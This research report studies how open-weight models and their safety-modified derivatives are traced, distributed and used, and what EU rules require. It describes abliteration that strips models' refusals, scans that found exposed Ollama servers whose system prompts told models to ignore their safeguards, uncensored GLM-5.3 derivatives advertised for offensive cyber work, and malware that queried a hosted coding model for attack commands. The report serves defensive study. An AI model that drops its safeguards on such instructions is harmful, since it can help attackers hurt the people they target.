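A small number of accounts distribute most of these models. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads and 20 received 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but that would be 65 accounts, and just 20 received 85.8%. In the data from 10a Labs, three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies.

The people who modify models are mostly different from the people who copy them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published originals, and only 24% of these also published compressed copies. Others made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals. Lineage is particularly useful here because someone who identifies a harmful model can follow the links to its copies without judging each copy separately.

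10a Labs argues that this copying keeps models available after the originals disappear. That seems right, but counting copies overstates how much people use them. In Sokhansanj's data, 47.5% of the repositories had some sign of quantization, but these received only 10.1% of the tracked downloads. Hugging Face's figures are also incomplete, because people get copies elsewhere. Lin and colleagues searched five other model-sharing platforms by name and author for the models they had found on Hugging Face, and found 3,826 (33%) on at least one.

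### Learning from a graph of models and datasets

A model's card may not mention whether the model refuses harmful requests, but it may name the parent or the training data. Lin and colleagues used such clues to classify models, an approach they call "guilt by association":

1. They collected 17,104 text models from Hugging Face and 1,309 datasets associated with them.
2. They built a graph that linked each model to the parents and datasets named in its metadata, and each dataset to its own sources.
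3. They labelled some examples for the program to learn from: 1,218 models without safeguards, 1,218 with safety training, and 171 datasets. They took the models without safeguards from a public directory and from uploaders' own tags. For the safety-trained models and the datasets, two people read the descriptions and kept only those they agreed on.
4. A program turned each item's description and stated origins into a list of numbers.
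5. It combined the lists of neighbouring items and used the result to predict a label for every model and dataset.

The combining step follows a simple formula:

*h*′(*v*) = sum over neighbours *u* of *α*(*v*, *u*) × *W* × *h*(*u*)

Here *h*(*u*) is the list of numbers for a neighbour *u*, and *W* is a grid of weights that the program learns from the labelled examples. The attention score *α*(*v*, *u*) determines how much that neighbour counts.

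Suppose someone uploads a derivative of Heron-8B with almost no description, but its metadata lists a safety-modified version as the parent and a collection of harmful text as training data. A keyword search might miss the model, but the program could still classify it correctly because its parent and training data both suggest that it has no safeguards.

Lin and colleagues trained the program on four-fifths of the labelled examples, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every example. It classified 98.9% of models correctly, compared with 74.2% for a search for telltale words and 85.4% for a language model that read each item's metadata.

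Lineage does not account for all of this improvement. A simpler method that passes labels from one linked item to the next scored 87.0%, so the links were much less effective without the descriptions. Lin and colleagues did not compare their program with one trained on the same descriptions without links, which would have shown how much the graph added. Removing the datasets from the graph lowered the score for models by only half a point.

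The labelled examples were also fairly easy to classify. Most of the models without safeguards were openly described that way, and many of the safety-trained ones came from well-known companies. The full collection was similar, since a search for words such as "uncensored" had found 15,732 of its 17,104 models. The program was mostly sorting models that were already suspect, not finding hidden ones among the hundreds of thousands on the hub.

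### How the researchers checked for errors

The program wrongly flagged one of Meta's small Llama models because its card included a warning about unpredictable output, as many responsible developers' cards do. It missed one uncensored dataset because the dataset had more links to safety-filtered datasets than to uncensored models or datasets. It was also unreliable for items with neither a description nor any links, which are the hardest cases for a human reader too.

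Lin and colleagues then tested how some of the models behaved. They randomly chose 48 flagged models, 12 made by each of four methods, and added the models' parents, which gave them 84 models classified as uncensored and 22 classified as safety-trained. They gave each model 55 harmful prompts. The uncensored models answered 69.3% without refusing, compared with 23.1% for the safety-trained models, and the researchers concluded that all 84 uncensored labels were correct.

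This is useful evidence that the program's labels match the models' real behaviour. But even if all 48 randomly chosen models were correctly labelled, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, or roughly 700 of the 11,598 flagged models.

The definition of "uncensored" is a bigger problem than the error rate. The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is a base model from Mistral that had no safeguards to remove. Many researchers use base models like this as a starting point for ordinary work. The list is therefore evidence of how many models lack safeguards, but not of how many people have removed them or how often the modified models are downloaded.

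As with tests that infer lineage, even a small error rate would produce many false results across the hub. Suppose 12,000 of 3.2 million models are uncensored and the program misclassifies 1.15% of both the uncensored models and the rest, as it did in the test. It would correctly flag about 11,900 models and wrongly flag about 36,700, so about three out of four flags would be false. A hub could use the flags to decide which models to test, but it could not safely act on them alone.

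Testing every model directly would avoid this problem, but Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least 10 minutes. At that rate, installing 3.2 million models would take one machine about 61 years, or 1,000 machines about three weeks, and testing them would take additional time. Most researchers couldn't do this, though a large company checking its own hub perhaps could.

### Uploaders who want to be found

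Safety-modified models seem to have better records of their origins than most models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs failed to determine the base model's origin for only 6.3% of the repositories it examined, while Jewitt and colleagues found that fewer than a third of all models on Hugging Face named a parent. The comparison is rough because 10a Labs looked for the original model family, not the immediate parent, and could often find the family in a model's name. Sokhansanj also used names to identify families, and notes that uploaders can conceal a model's family.

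These uploaders probably name the parent model because they want people to download their versions. A name like "Heron-8B-Uncensored" advertises both the parent's abilities and the missing safeguards to anyone searching for them. An uploader who left out the parent would lose much of the audience.

This makes the 6.3% a poor guide to harmful models in general. All of these studies relied heavily on words that uploaders used to attract attention, so they could find few models whose makers wanted to avoid attention. Nobody knows how many unadvertised models there are, but if there were as many as advertised ones and nobody could identify their parents, the share with a known origin would fall from 94% to 47%.

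Models can be hard to identify in web services, where their names are no longer useful advertising. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications that appeared to offer uncensored text. They read settings pages and users' discussions and monitored network traffic, but could identify the underlying models for only 65 (35%). One erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had given two open models generic new names. The researchers learned the original names from discussions among its users.

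Those services were looking for customers, but someone who modifies a model for private use may never publish it. Without the model file, investigators cannot run weight-based tests either.

Finding public models still has some value because many people who would misuse a model lack the skill or patience to modify one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that there was a gap between doing that and distributing such models on a mass scale. Inexperienced users also find these models more easily because of the labels that help researchers count them.

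### Is a safety-modified model harmful in itself?

Makers of safety-modified models say a model without refusals is a general tool. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed software that removes refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the change turns a model into "an answering machine". In the WYSU report, he compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable to ask.

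Some security work requires answers that ordinary models refuse to give, such as attack code for testing a company's defences. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a start-up that sells access to safety-modified models for such work. The start-up's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, also offers the models to content-safety teams, researchers and defence contractors. The start-up has an interest in emphasising these uses, but Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards can help with security research and with catching criminals.

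Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counter-terrorism research consortium, accepts some of this. He said in the same report that police might use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. But he worries about the encouragement these models give as well as the information they provide. In demonstrations, some responded to a plan for a bomb with cheerful praise, which Hunter fears could push an isolated person further towards violence.

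Hunter's point is a good reply to the comparison with a search engine, because a search engine does not congratulate its users. The cheerful manner probably comes from the original model's training as a friendly assistant, and it becomes dangerous when the refusals are gone. But a demonstration shows only that a model can respond this way, not how often such responses have influenced anyone.

Other critics object to how people distribute the models. According to 商傳媒, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was alarmed that an American company could sell dangerous capabilities without oversight. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain why models refuse, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

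Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into computer systems or generate malicious code, but a model can lack refusals without being designed for either purpose. The rules are clearer about deepfakes, since they prohibit content that depicts people without their explicit consent. Hawkins and colleagues found no reference to consent in any of the model cards they examined. A deepfake model's name and description can therefore show that it probably breaks the rules, whereas a safety-modified text model's lineage shows only that it may answer more requests.

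Applications give a better idea of what people want safety-modified models for. Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models and found 229 applications that used them. Two reviewers judged that most had benign purposes and 14 (6%) were for malicious services. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, which some people would not call malicious.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model, and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. Its definition covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploited the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. 10a Labs did not check its labels against human judgements, so the higher rate may reflect classification errors. It may also reflect the later date or the different definition.

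10a Labs concludes that the documentation of applications reveals more about deployment than the models' own metadata does, which is a good reason to trace models into applications instead of stopping at the hub. But an application's code shows only what its developer built it to do, so finding a hacking tool on GitHub doesn't tell us how many companies it was used against, if any.

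## What can be learned about use after download?

Researchers can observe some uses of open models directly, mostly when a user's activity reaches someone else's computer. They can scan the internet for model servers that accept requests from strangers, and companies that host models can count what their customers send. For everything else, researchers depend on what users disclose and what investigators discover. A model running privately on a laptop seldom appears in this evidence.

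### Scanning the internet for model servers

Ollama is a free program for running open models on your own machine. By default, it accepts requests only from that machine. Changing one setting can expose the Ollama server to the internet, and so can the standard way of running it in Docker, a system for packaging software. Ollama has no built-in password check, so anyone who finds an exposed server can request a list of its models.

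For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for these servers every day for a year. They tried Ollama's default port (a numbered channel for network traffic) at every public address in IPv4, the older internet addressing system. When a server answered, they requested its list of models and its software version, but sent it no prompts. In *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne describes a similar project it did with Censys, a firm that scans the internet.

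| | Xu and colleagues | SentinelOne |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the study | 362 days of data, to February 2026 | 293 days |
| Addresses found in total | 152,137 | 175,108 |
| Addresses seen only once | 26.4% | 36% |
| Most common model families | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma 3 | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma 2 |

The totals are much higher than the number of servers online at any one time. Xu and colleagues found an average of 13,254 servers per day and 16,059 on the last day. Some machines may also have been counted several times because internet providers often give the same machine a new address.

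The daily figures are also too low because the scan by Xu and colleagues missed servers on ports it did not check. Censys' earlier search, *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 open Ollama servers, more than a quarter of them on other ports. If that share still held in February 2026, the true number on the last day would have been at least 21,400 (16,059 ÷ 0.75). The scan also missed servers behind firewalls or login pages, and those with only newer IPv6 addresses. Most private use would be in this group, since Ollama does not accept outside connections by default.

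Even for a visible server, a list of installed models is weak evidence of what people use. The most common model in the year-long scan was smollm2:135m, which was on about 6,400 servers a day by January 2026. It has only 135 million parameters and is far less capable than most models people choose for serious work, so many of these installations may be forgotten tests. Xu and colleagues see signs that people deploy models and then leave them in this way.

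SentinelOne and Censys learned more about what the servers were used for by reading system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. They found at least 201 servers with standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. An operator can give these instructions to an ordinary model without changing its weights, so tracing the model's lineage or testing its file would reveal nothing unusual.

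A Reuters report on the project (Carrier Management, 2026) adds that the researchers could see system prompts for about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed, but the instructions given to the other three quarters are unknown. A harmful instruction is evidence of what an operator wanted, but investigators would need the requests and answers to know what happened. An intruder could also use an innocent operator's server for spam without changing its system prompt.

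The published scan counts servers and their settings, not crimes. The Reuters report on the scan mostly describes what criminals could do with the servers, though Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal". An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that hackers are exploiting thousands of open models for crimes such as scams and phishing.

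Finding a server's owner is also difficult. SentinelOne could not determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of its addresses, depending on the method. Xu and colleagues found a hostname for 43% of theirs, and more than half of those hostnames pointed to a cloud or hosting company. The company may know which customer rents the machine, but outsiders usually do not.

### Counting requests at a hosting service

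Companies that run open models for other people have better evidence of use, because every request passes through their systems. OpenRouter forwards requests to more than 300 open and closed models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's records, which cover over 100 trillion tokens. The records include the model, time and length of each request, but not its text.

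Open models processed about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Token counts are much better evidence of use than download counts, because each token is part of a request that someone sent or an answer that a model produced. The records can also show the use of a derivative separately from that of its parent. Models from TNG, a German company known for merging DeepSeek models, processed 1.13 trillion tokens in about a year, compared with 14.37 trillion for DeepSeek's own models.

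To find out what people used models for, OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts and responses, sampling only customers who had agreed in return for a discount. A Google tool assigned topics based on up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and the researchers received only the categories. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of open-model tokens and programming for 15–20%.

These categories are too broad to separate harmful uses from harmless ones. "Roleplay" includes games, character chat and anything the tool classified as adult content. No main category covers fraud or malware, so a phishing email might be counted as business writing. People who use a model for crime also have a good reason to refuse the discount.

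Token counts give more weight to long requests. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens of input, so the percentages don't show how many people use models for each purpose.

The mix of uses has probably changed since 2025. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports that open models reached 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of mid-2026. That figure covers only tokens attributed to named models, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure of one third. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 were open, and seven of those were Chinese. Roleplay accounted for only about 33% of the use of Chinese open models in 2025, so the figure of 52% for roleplay across all open models may now be too high.

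OpenRouter's records also leave out models that people run themselves. Small models lost share on the service in 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues warn that their total use may have grown, because people run small models on their own machines most often. If Quill's users all switched from a hosted model to the 4-bit copy of Heron-Letters, OpenRouter's records would show a decline in use even if those users wrote more letters.

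### Surveys and publications

Surveys can reach some of the people who run their own models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models* describes a May 2026 survey, carried out with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, and 51% of that group (about 40% of all the developers surveyed) ran them in production, meaning in a finished service and not just in experiments.

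These figures are useful for judging how common open models are in software development. They don't measure how many people use the resulting applications, and like other surveys, they probably miss developers who have reason to hide how they use the models.

Company accounts on the hub are even less direct evidence of use after download. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had verified accounts. An account shows some interest in the hub, but a company may use it only to publish its own models.

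Research papers are more specific, because readers cannot repeat the work without knowing which model or dataset it used. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan used papers to find that withdrawn face datasets were still in use. But papers are a far better source on universities than on businesses, and a paper on a medical model does not show that any hospital uses it.

Patents and procurement notices could add evidence of use by companies and governments. A patent application may name an open model but describe a product that nobody has built. A procurement notice may name the model a public agency wants, but the agency could cancel the contract or the supplier could later switch models. To confirm use, someone would have to follow up with the company or agency.

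### LAMEHUG and the model named in its code

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified a phishing campaign against government officials. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the attackers sent a ZIP file that looked like a ministry document but contained malware, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. The team linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

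The malware used an open model during the attack:

1. A victim opened the attachment, which started the malware.
2. The malware sent a written description of a task to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's programming model, through Hugging Face's online service.
3. The model returned short Windows commands for collecting system information and documents.
4. The malware ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

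Investigators could identify the model because each request from the malware had to include its name. Google, which calls the malware PromptSteal, describes a compiled script inside it that queries the model by its full name. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, also lists the model and the service. The published accounts do not mention a model card, dependency manifest or bill of materials helping with the discovery.

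Tracing the model's lineage would not have given any warning either. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct is an ordinary coding model, so a search for safety-modified models would have missed it. The commands were also of a kind that system administrators use.

The attack left evidence with Hugging Face because the attackers used a hosted copy of the model. According to an analysis by Cato Networks in the AI Incident Database, they used about 270 Hugging Face tokens, which are access keys tied to accounts. A hosting company could look for other requests made with those keys and block the accounts.

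If the attackers had run the same model on their own server, the malware might have contained only the server's address. Investigators would then have known that it used some language model, but perhaps not which one. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's threat analysts are closely watching the malware's reliance on an open model.

### Chat services and military research

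The operators of illicit chat services have more reason to hide their models. Lin and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 212 malicious applications that identified only eight underlying models. In their own study, they examined settings pages, network traffic and users' discussions, and found 52 web applications that used uncensored models.

They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, where experienced users explained how to build alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. Such instructions are useful only if readers know which model to download, so the users had a reason to name it. But a listing shows only what someone offered or recommended, so counting victims would require other evidence.

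Once the researchers knew the name of a model behind one of these services, model cards and lineage links helped them establish that the model was uncensored. They also found from the licences that at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models were being used in breach of their terms. But they still had to rely on the service or its users to learn which model it used.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military purposes, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. The researchers had named Llama in their paper, so reporters did not need a bill of materials or a test of the model's weights to identify the base model.

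The paper is good evidence that the researchers adapted Llama for military work. It doesn't show that soldiers used ChatBIT in an operation.

### Beneficial uses that people publicise

Beneficial uses often become known because the people involved want attention, funding or more users. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes two examples in the introduction to Mozilla's report. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. The models' licence is meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model on their phones.

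The cassava model works without a phone signal, so hosting companies would have no record of the farmers' requests and an internet scan would not find the phones. If nobody had publicised the project, it would be as hard to detect as someone using Heron-Letters on a laptop. Krikorian's account makes the use public but does not name the model or its parent, so a reader cannot connect the use to a lineage graph. Mozilla supports open AI, so it has good reason to choose appealing examples.

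Science produces more systematic records of use. Hugging Face reports that researchers increasingly use open models and datasets for protein folding, drug discovery and molecular dynamics, which simulates how molecules move. Their papers can identify both which model or dataset they used and why, while most public stories about AI applications don't.

### Which uses leave a record

Harmful and beneficial uses differ in how likely they are to leave a record, but neither kind is always easier to find. Scientists normally name the models they use, but nobody investigates ordinary uses such as writing a letter to a landlord. Although criminals normally hide the model they used, a serious crime may have victims and investigators, and abusive images can reach hotlines and police. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for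 making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Comparing the numbers of known beneficial and harmful cases is misleading when one kind is more likely to become public than the other. Suppose people use Heron-8B for 99,000 beneficial tasks and 1,000 harmful ones. If 0.1% of the beneficial tasks and 2% of the harmful ones become public, the record will contain 99 beneficial cases and 20 harmful ones. About 17% of the recorded cases would be harmful, although the true share was 1%. If harmful tasks were less likely than beneficial ones to become public, the recorded share would be too low instead.

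Researchers can correct for this only if they know both reporting rates, and they rarely know either. The rates also vary within each group. Experts are more likely to investigate malware aimed at a government than a fraud against one pensioner, and a national language project is more likely to appear in a report than a small firm's document search.

The identified cases are more useful for learning how a harm happens than how often it happens. LAMEHUG alone is enough to show that attackers can use an ordinary coding model to generate commands during an attack, and defenders can look for similar requests.

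### The privacy objection

Researchers could learn much more if software for running models reported every prompt to the model's developer, but this would remove one of the main reasons to run a model privately. Mozilla lists cost and privacy as developers' top reasons for choosing models, and Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* names data privacy and control among the reasons for adopting open ones. A doctor summarising patients' records or a journalist protecting a source may choose a local model so that no outside company sees the text.

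Monitoring everyone would also be a poor way to catch determined criminals, who could replace the software or disconnect the computer from the internet. The people easiest to monitor would be those who had no reason to change the default settings.

A common reply is that researchers often need only aggregate data (totals that do not identify individuals), as in OpenRouter's study. A service could publish how many tokens Heron-8B processed for translation, programming and business letters each month without releasing anyone's text. Heron Labs could use those figures to choose which abilities to test or which safety warnings to write first.

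This protects users only if the data is also collected carefully. OpenRouter's classifier has to process part of the sampled prompts, even though the researchers see only categories. Totals for very small groups can also identify people. For example, if only one hospital in a country uses a model, the country's total is that hospital's total.

The scans involve a similar trade-off. Xu and colleagues collected model names and software versions but kept individual addresses private so that nobody could use the data as a list of targets. SentinelOne and Censys learned more about what operators intended because they also examined system prompts, which can contain a company's private instructions.

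Aggregate data are much less useful for rare harms. If a service samples 0.25% of requests, someone who sends 100 requests for help with an attack has about a 22% chance of at least one being sampled (1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰). The classifier would then have to label that request harmful, and an aggregate total would not identify the sender.

After a crime, investigators can often start with evidence from the victim. CERT-UA identified the Qwen model used by the LAMEHUG malware by examining the malware sent in a phishing campaign, without needing records of other Qwen users' prompts. A hosting company can preserve logs for the accounts involved without handing over other customers' logs. If the model runs only on the offender's computer, police may have to seize it to get the same evidence.

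## Would laws and platform rules close the gaps?

European law now requires developers of large AI models to keep records, and from December 2027 it will require makers of most commercial software to list its components. These duties would add records at the two ends of the Heron chain, but almost none for the fine-tune and the 4-bit copy in the middle, whose makers mostly fall outside the rules. Hugging Face handles every upload to its hub and could cover those middle steps, but only with stricter rules than it has now.

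### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main ones:

1. Keep technical documentation, including how the model was trained and tested, and give it to the authorities on request.
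2. Give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

The second duty comes closest to a bill of materials. Prighter's *Annex XII* reproduces the Act's minimum contents for this information. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, methods of distribution and licence, and the type and provenance of its training data, but not its parent model. The information also flows only downstream, so Heron Labs would have to tell an application's maker about Heron-8B, but the maker would not have to tell Heron Labs about the application.

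In fact Heron Labs would probably owe the application's maker nothing. The first two duties do not apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption is partly reasonable, because anyone can read the public repository. But a developer can meet those conditions without naming a parent model or any datasets. Heron Labs would still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

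According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, developers lose the exemption if they charge for the model, even through a separate licence for commercial use. A company that sells licences must therefore keep fuller records than one that lets anyone copy its model, although the freely copied model is harder to trace.

These duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A recent amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the law firm Steptoe points out that it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

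The Commission has not yet asked for technical standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead. Without a standard format, one company's software may not be able to read another company's documentation.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) at least lets application makers report a provider that has broken the rules, for example by publishing no training summary. They cannot complain anonymously, and they must know whose model they are using. If the hobbyist had left the parent field blank, Quill's maker would not have known to complain about Heron Labs.

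### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too, but only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as training the original did. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

The Heron example shows how far below. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

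If Heron Labs trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If the freelancer fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens of letters, she used about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. She would need 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold, and the hobbyist did no training.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. For Heron-8B, this fallback would be about a seventh of the real threshold, but still about 70,000 times the computing the freelancer used.

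Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only the modification. That documentation would help with tracing, since it should start with what was modified, but the rule covers too few derivatives to add much to the lineage graph.

### Component lists under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of hardware and software products to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. As adopted, the Act applies this duty from 11 December 2027. A separate duty to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026.

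Three features of the SBOM duty limit its value for tracing models:

- The list needs to cover only top-level dependencies, meaning the components that the product uses directly. Quill's maker could stop at the 4-bit copy without mentioning Heron-Letters or Heron-8B.
- The manufacturer does not have to publish the list. Authorities can ask for it, but the freelancer cannot.
- The Act defines software as computer code, while a file of weights contains numbers. It is unclear whether a manufacturer must list the model at all, as opposed to the library that runs it.

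Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties and do not have to produce an SBOM. A company that sells a product containing open-source components gets no such relief. It must list the direct components, check them with due care, and tell their maintainers about any vulnerability it finds.

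That last duty covers warnings sent upstream, from a product's maker to a component's maker. The freelancer needs to send a warning downstream, so the Act would help her only if Quill's maker had listed the model and its parents.

### Guidance from the G7 and the US

The G7 cybersecurity agencies' list of 50 minimum elements describes something close to a full AIBOM. Despite the word "minimum", the list is voluntary, because the G7 cannot make law. It becomes binding when a buyer writes it into a contract, so it has the most influence on companies that sell to large organisations.

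In the US, a 2021 executive order brought SBOMs into guidance on federal software purchasing, so a supplier may have to provide one if an agency asks. A law passed in 2022 is stricter for medical devices. It requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM when they apply for approval. The law lists commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, but not models or datasets.

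### The Heron chain under these rules

Suppose everyone in the chain is in the EU and does only what the law requires, and Quill is still on sale in 2028.

| Link | Record the law would add | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| PlainLetters to Heron-8B | The public summary of training content, if it names PlainLetters | Anyone |
| Heron-8B to Heron-Letters | None, because the fine-tuning is far below the threshold | – |
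| Heron-Letters to the 4-bit copy | None | – |
| The 4-bit copy to Quill | An SBOM with the library that runs the model, and perhaps the model | Quill's maker, and authorities on request |
| Quill to the customer's letters | Perhaps a mark showing that AI wrote the text | Anyone with a tool that detects the mark |

The first row is less certain than it looks. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its articles, describe the summary as a list of the main data collections with a narrative account of other sources. That account could easily cover a small dataset like PlainLetters without naming it.

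The last row comes from the AI Act's transparency rules, which require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The Act makes an exception for tools that only help with standard editing, so Quill might not need to add marks. A mark would show that software produced the letter, but the Act does not require it to identify the model.

### A ban based on what a system does

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned some AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. According to the recitals of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers may not put a system on the market if it is intended to produce such images. They also may not release a general image tool that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. For users, the ban covers only deliberate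 attempts to make such images.

The second case fits the image editors that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested on Hugging Face, most of which undressed a person on request. An authority would apply the ban by testing the editor, without needing its lineage. The recitals also list abuse detection and misuse reporting among the possible safeguards, so some hosted services may start keeping better evidence of use.

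The ban may not cover every component. It applies to AI systems, and a LoRA adapter for depicting a particular woman does nothing until someone loads it into other software, so its uploader may argue that it is not a system. Under the recitals, what a provider of an open-source release must do about reported misuse depends partly on how it distributed the system, presumably because a developer cannot recall published weights.

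### Checks at upload

Hugging Face could fill the two empty rows in the table by making the parent field required. Uploaders would then have to name a parent or state that they had trained the model from scratch.

A compulsory field for the parent model would help when producers forget to name it, which seems to cause many of the gaps. Naming the parent takes one line, so the burden would be small if the requirement stopped there. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 64% of producers published only one to five models a year, and few of them would welcome a form with 50 elements. Producers would benefit too, since 48.8% rated disclosure of the base model as critical when they choose a model, compared with 25.0% of the people who build applications.

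The hub could also check the parent an uploader declares, since it has both models' weights. At the 2025 rate of about 3,000 new models a day, that would take about 3,000 tests a day, and with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hub would wrongly question about 30 uploaders a day. If an uploader declared no parent, the hub could compare the model with 1,000 popular candidates. Even if every uploader left the field blank, this would take about 3 million tests a day, and an error rate of one in a million would produce about three false links. Either workload is far more manageable than the 3 billion tests needed to cover the existing hub.

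This check would still pass the hobbyist's upload, because his copy is related to Heron-8B, as a grandchild. To correct the record, the hub would have to look for a closer match among Heron-8B's other derivatives. It should then show the result as inferred lineage next to the declared parent, so that the uploader can dispute it.

Checks on the text of a model card are much weaker. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository contained a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. It was among the hub's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads, before Hugging Face removed it. Requiring a complete card would not have stopped the attackers,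 because they had copied OpenAI's. Users could have identified the imitation if a rule had required models presented as OpenAI's to be signed with OpenAI's key.

### Gated downloads

Uploaders can already gate a model, so that users must log in and accept conditions before downloading it. They can also review each request by hand, as in Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration of how a developer might select security partners.

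A gate gives the publisher a list of the people who received the files, which open releases usually lack. If the freelancer had gated Heron-Letters, she would have had the hobbyist's account name and could have warned him about the bank details. She still would not have known about Quill, because the gate would have listed only people who got the files directly from her, and Quill's maker downloaded the hobbyist's ungated copy.

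Gates can also make tracing harder. Bouchaud and Semenzin left private and gated demos out of their audit, so a gate can hide a harmful component from outside researchers as well as from casual users. European rules also discourage gates. PPC Land reports that collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as charging for the model, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain. A developer that asks for names to learn who uses its model could lose the open-source exemption.

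### One removal and several models left up

Hugging Face's content policy gives the company broad powers to remove content and suspend accounts, though uploaders can complain about its decisions. The policy bans content designed to damage systems or generate malicious code. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, uploaders must also take active steps to reduce the risks before uploading anything that people could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

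The policy's effect depends on how the company applies it. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model. An uploader called Audnai had named it "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found in November that similar models were still available:

- Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, behind a gate, and said it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its own tests.
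- The same account advertised an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another open model.
- A different uploader, dealignai, described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what people type.

Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others. It may have had a good reason, such as a complaint about that model alone. But missing lineage does not explain the difference. The two GLM-5.3 derivatives that remained had the parent's name in their titles, and dealignai's description was more open about the model's purpose than many model cards are. A moderator who had just removed one derivative could have found the others with a search.

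The danger is real, not just marketing. Stokel-Walker reports that in September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions had been removed.

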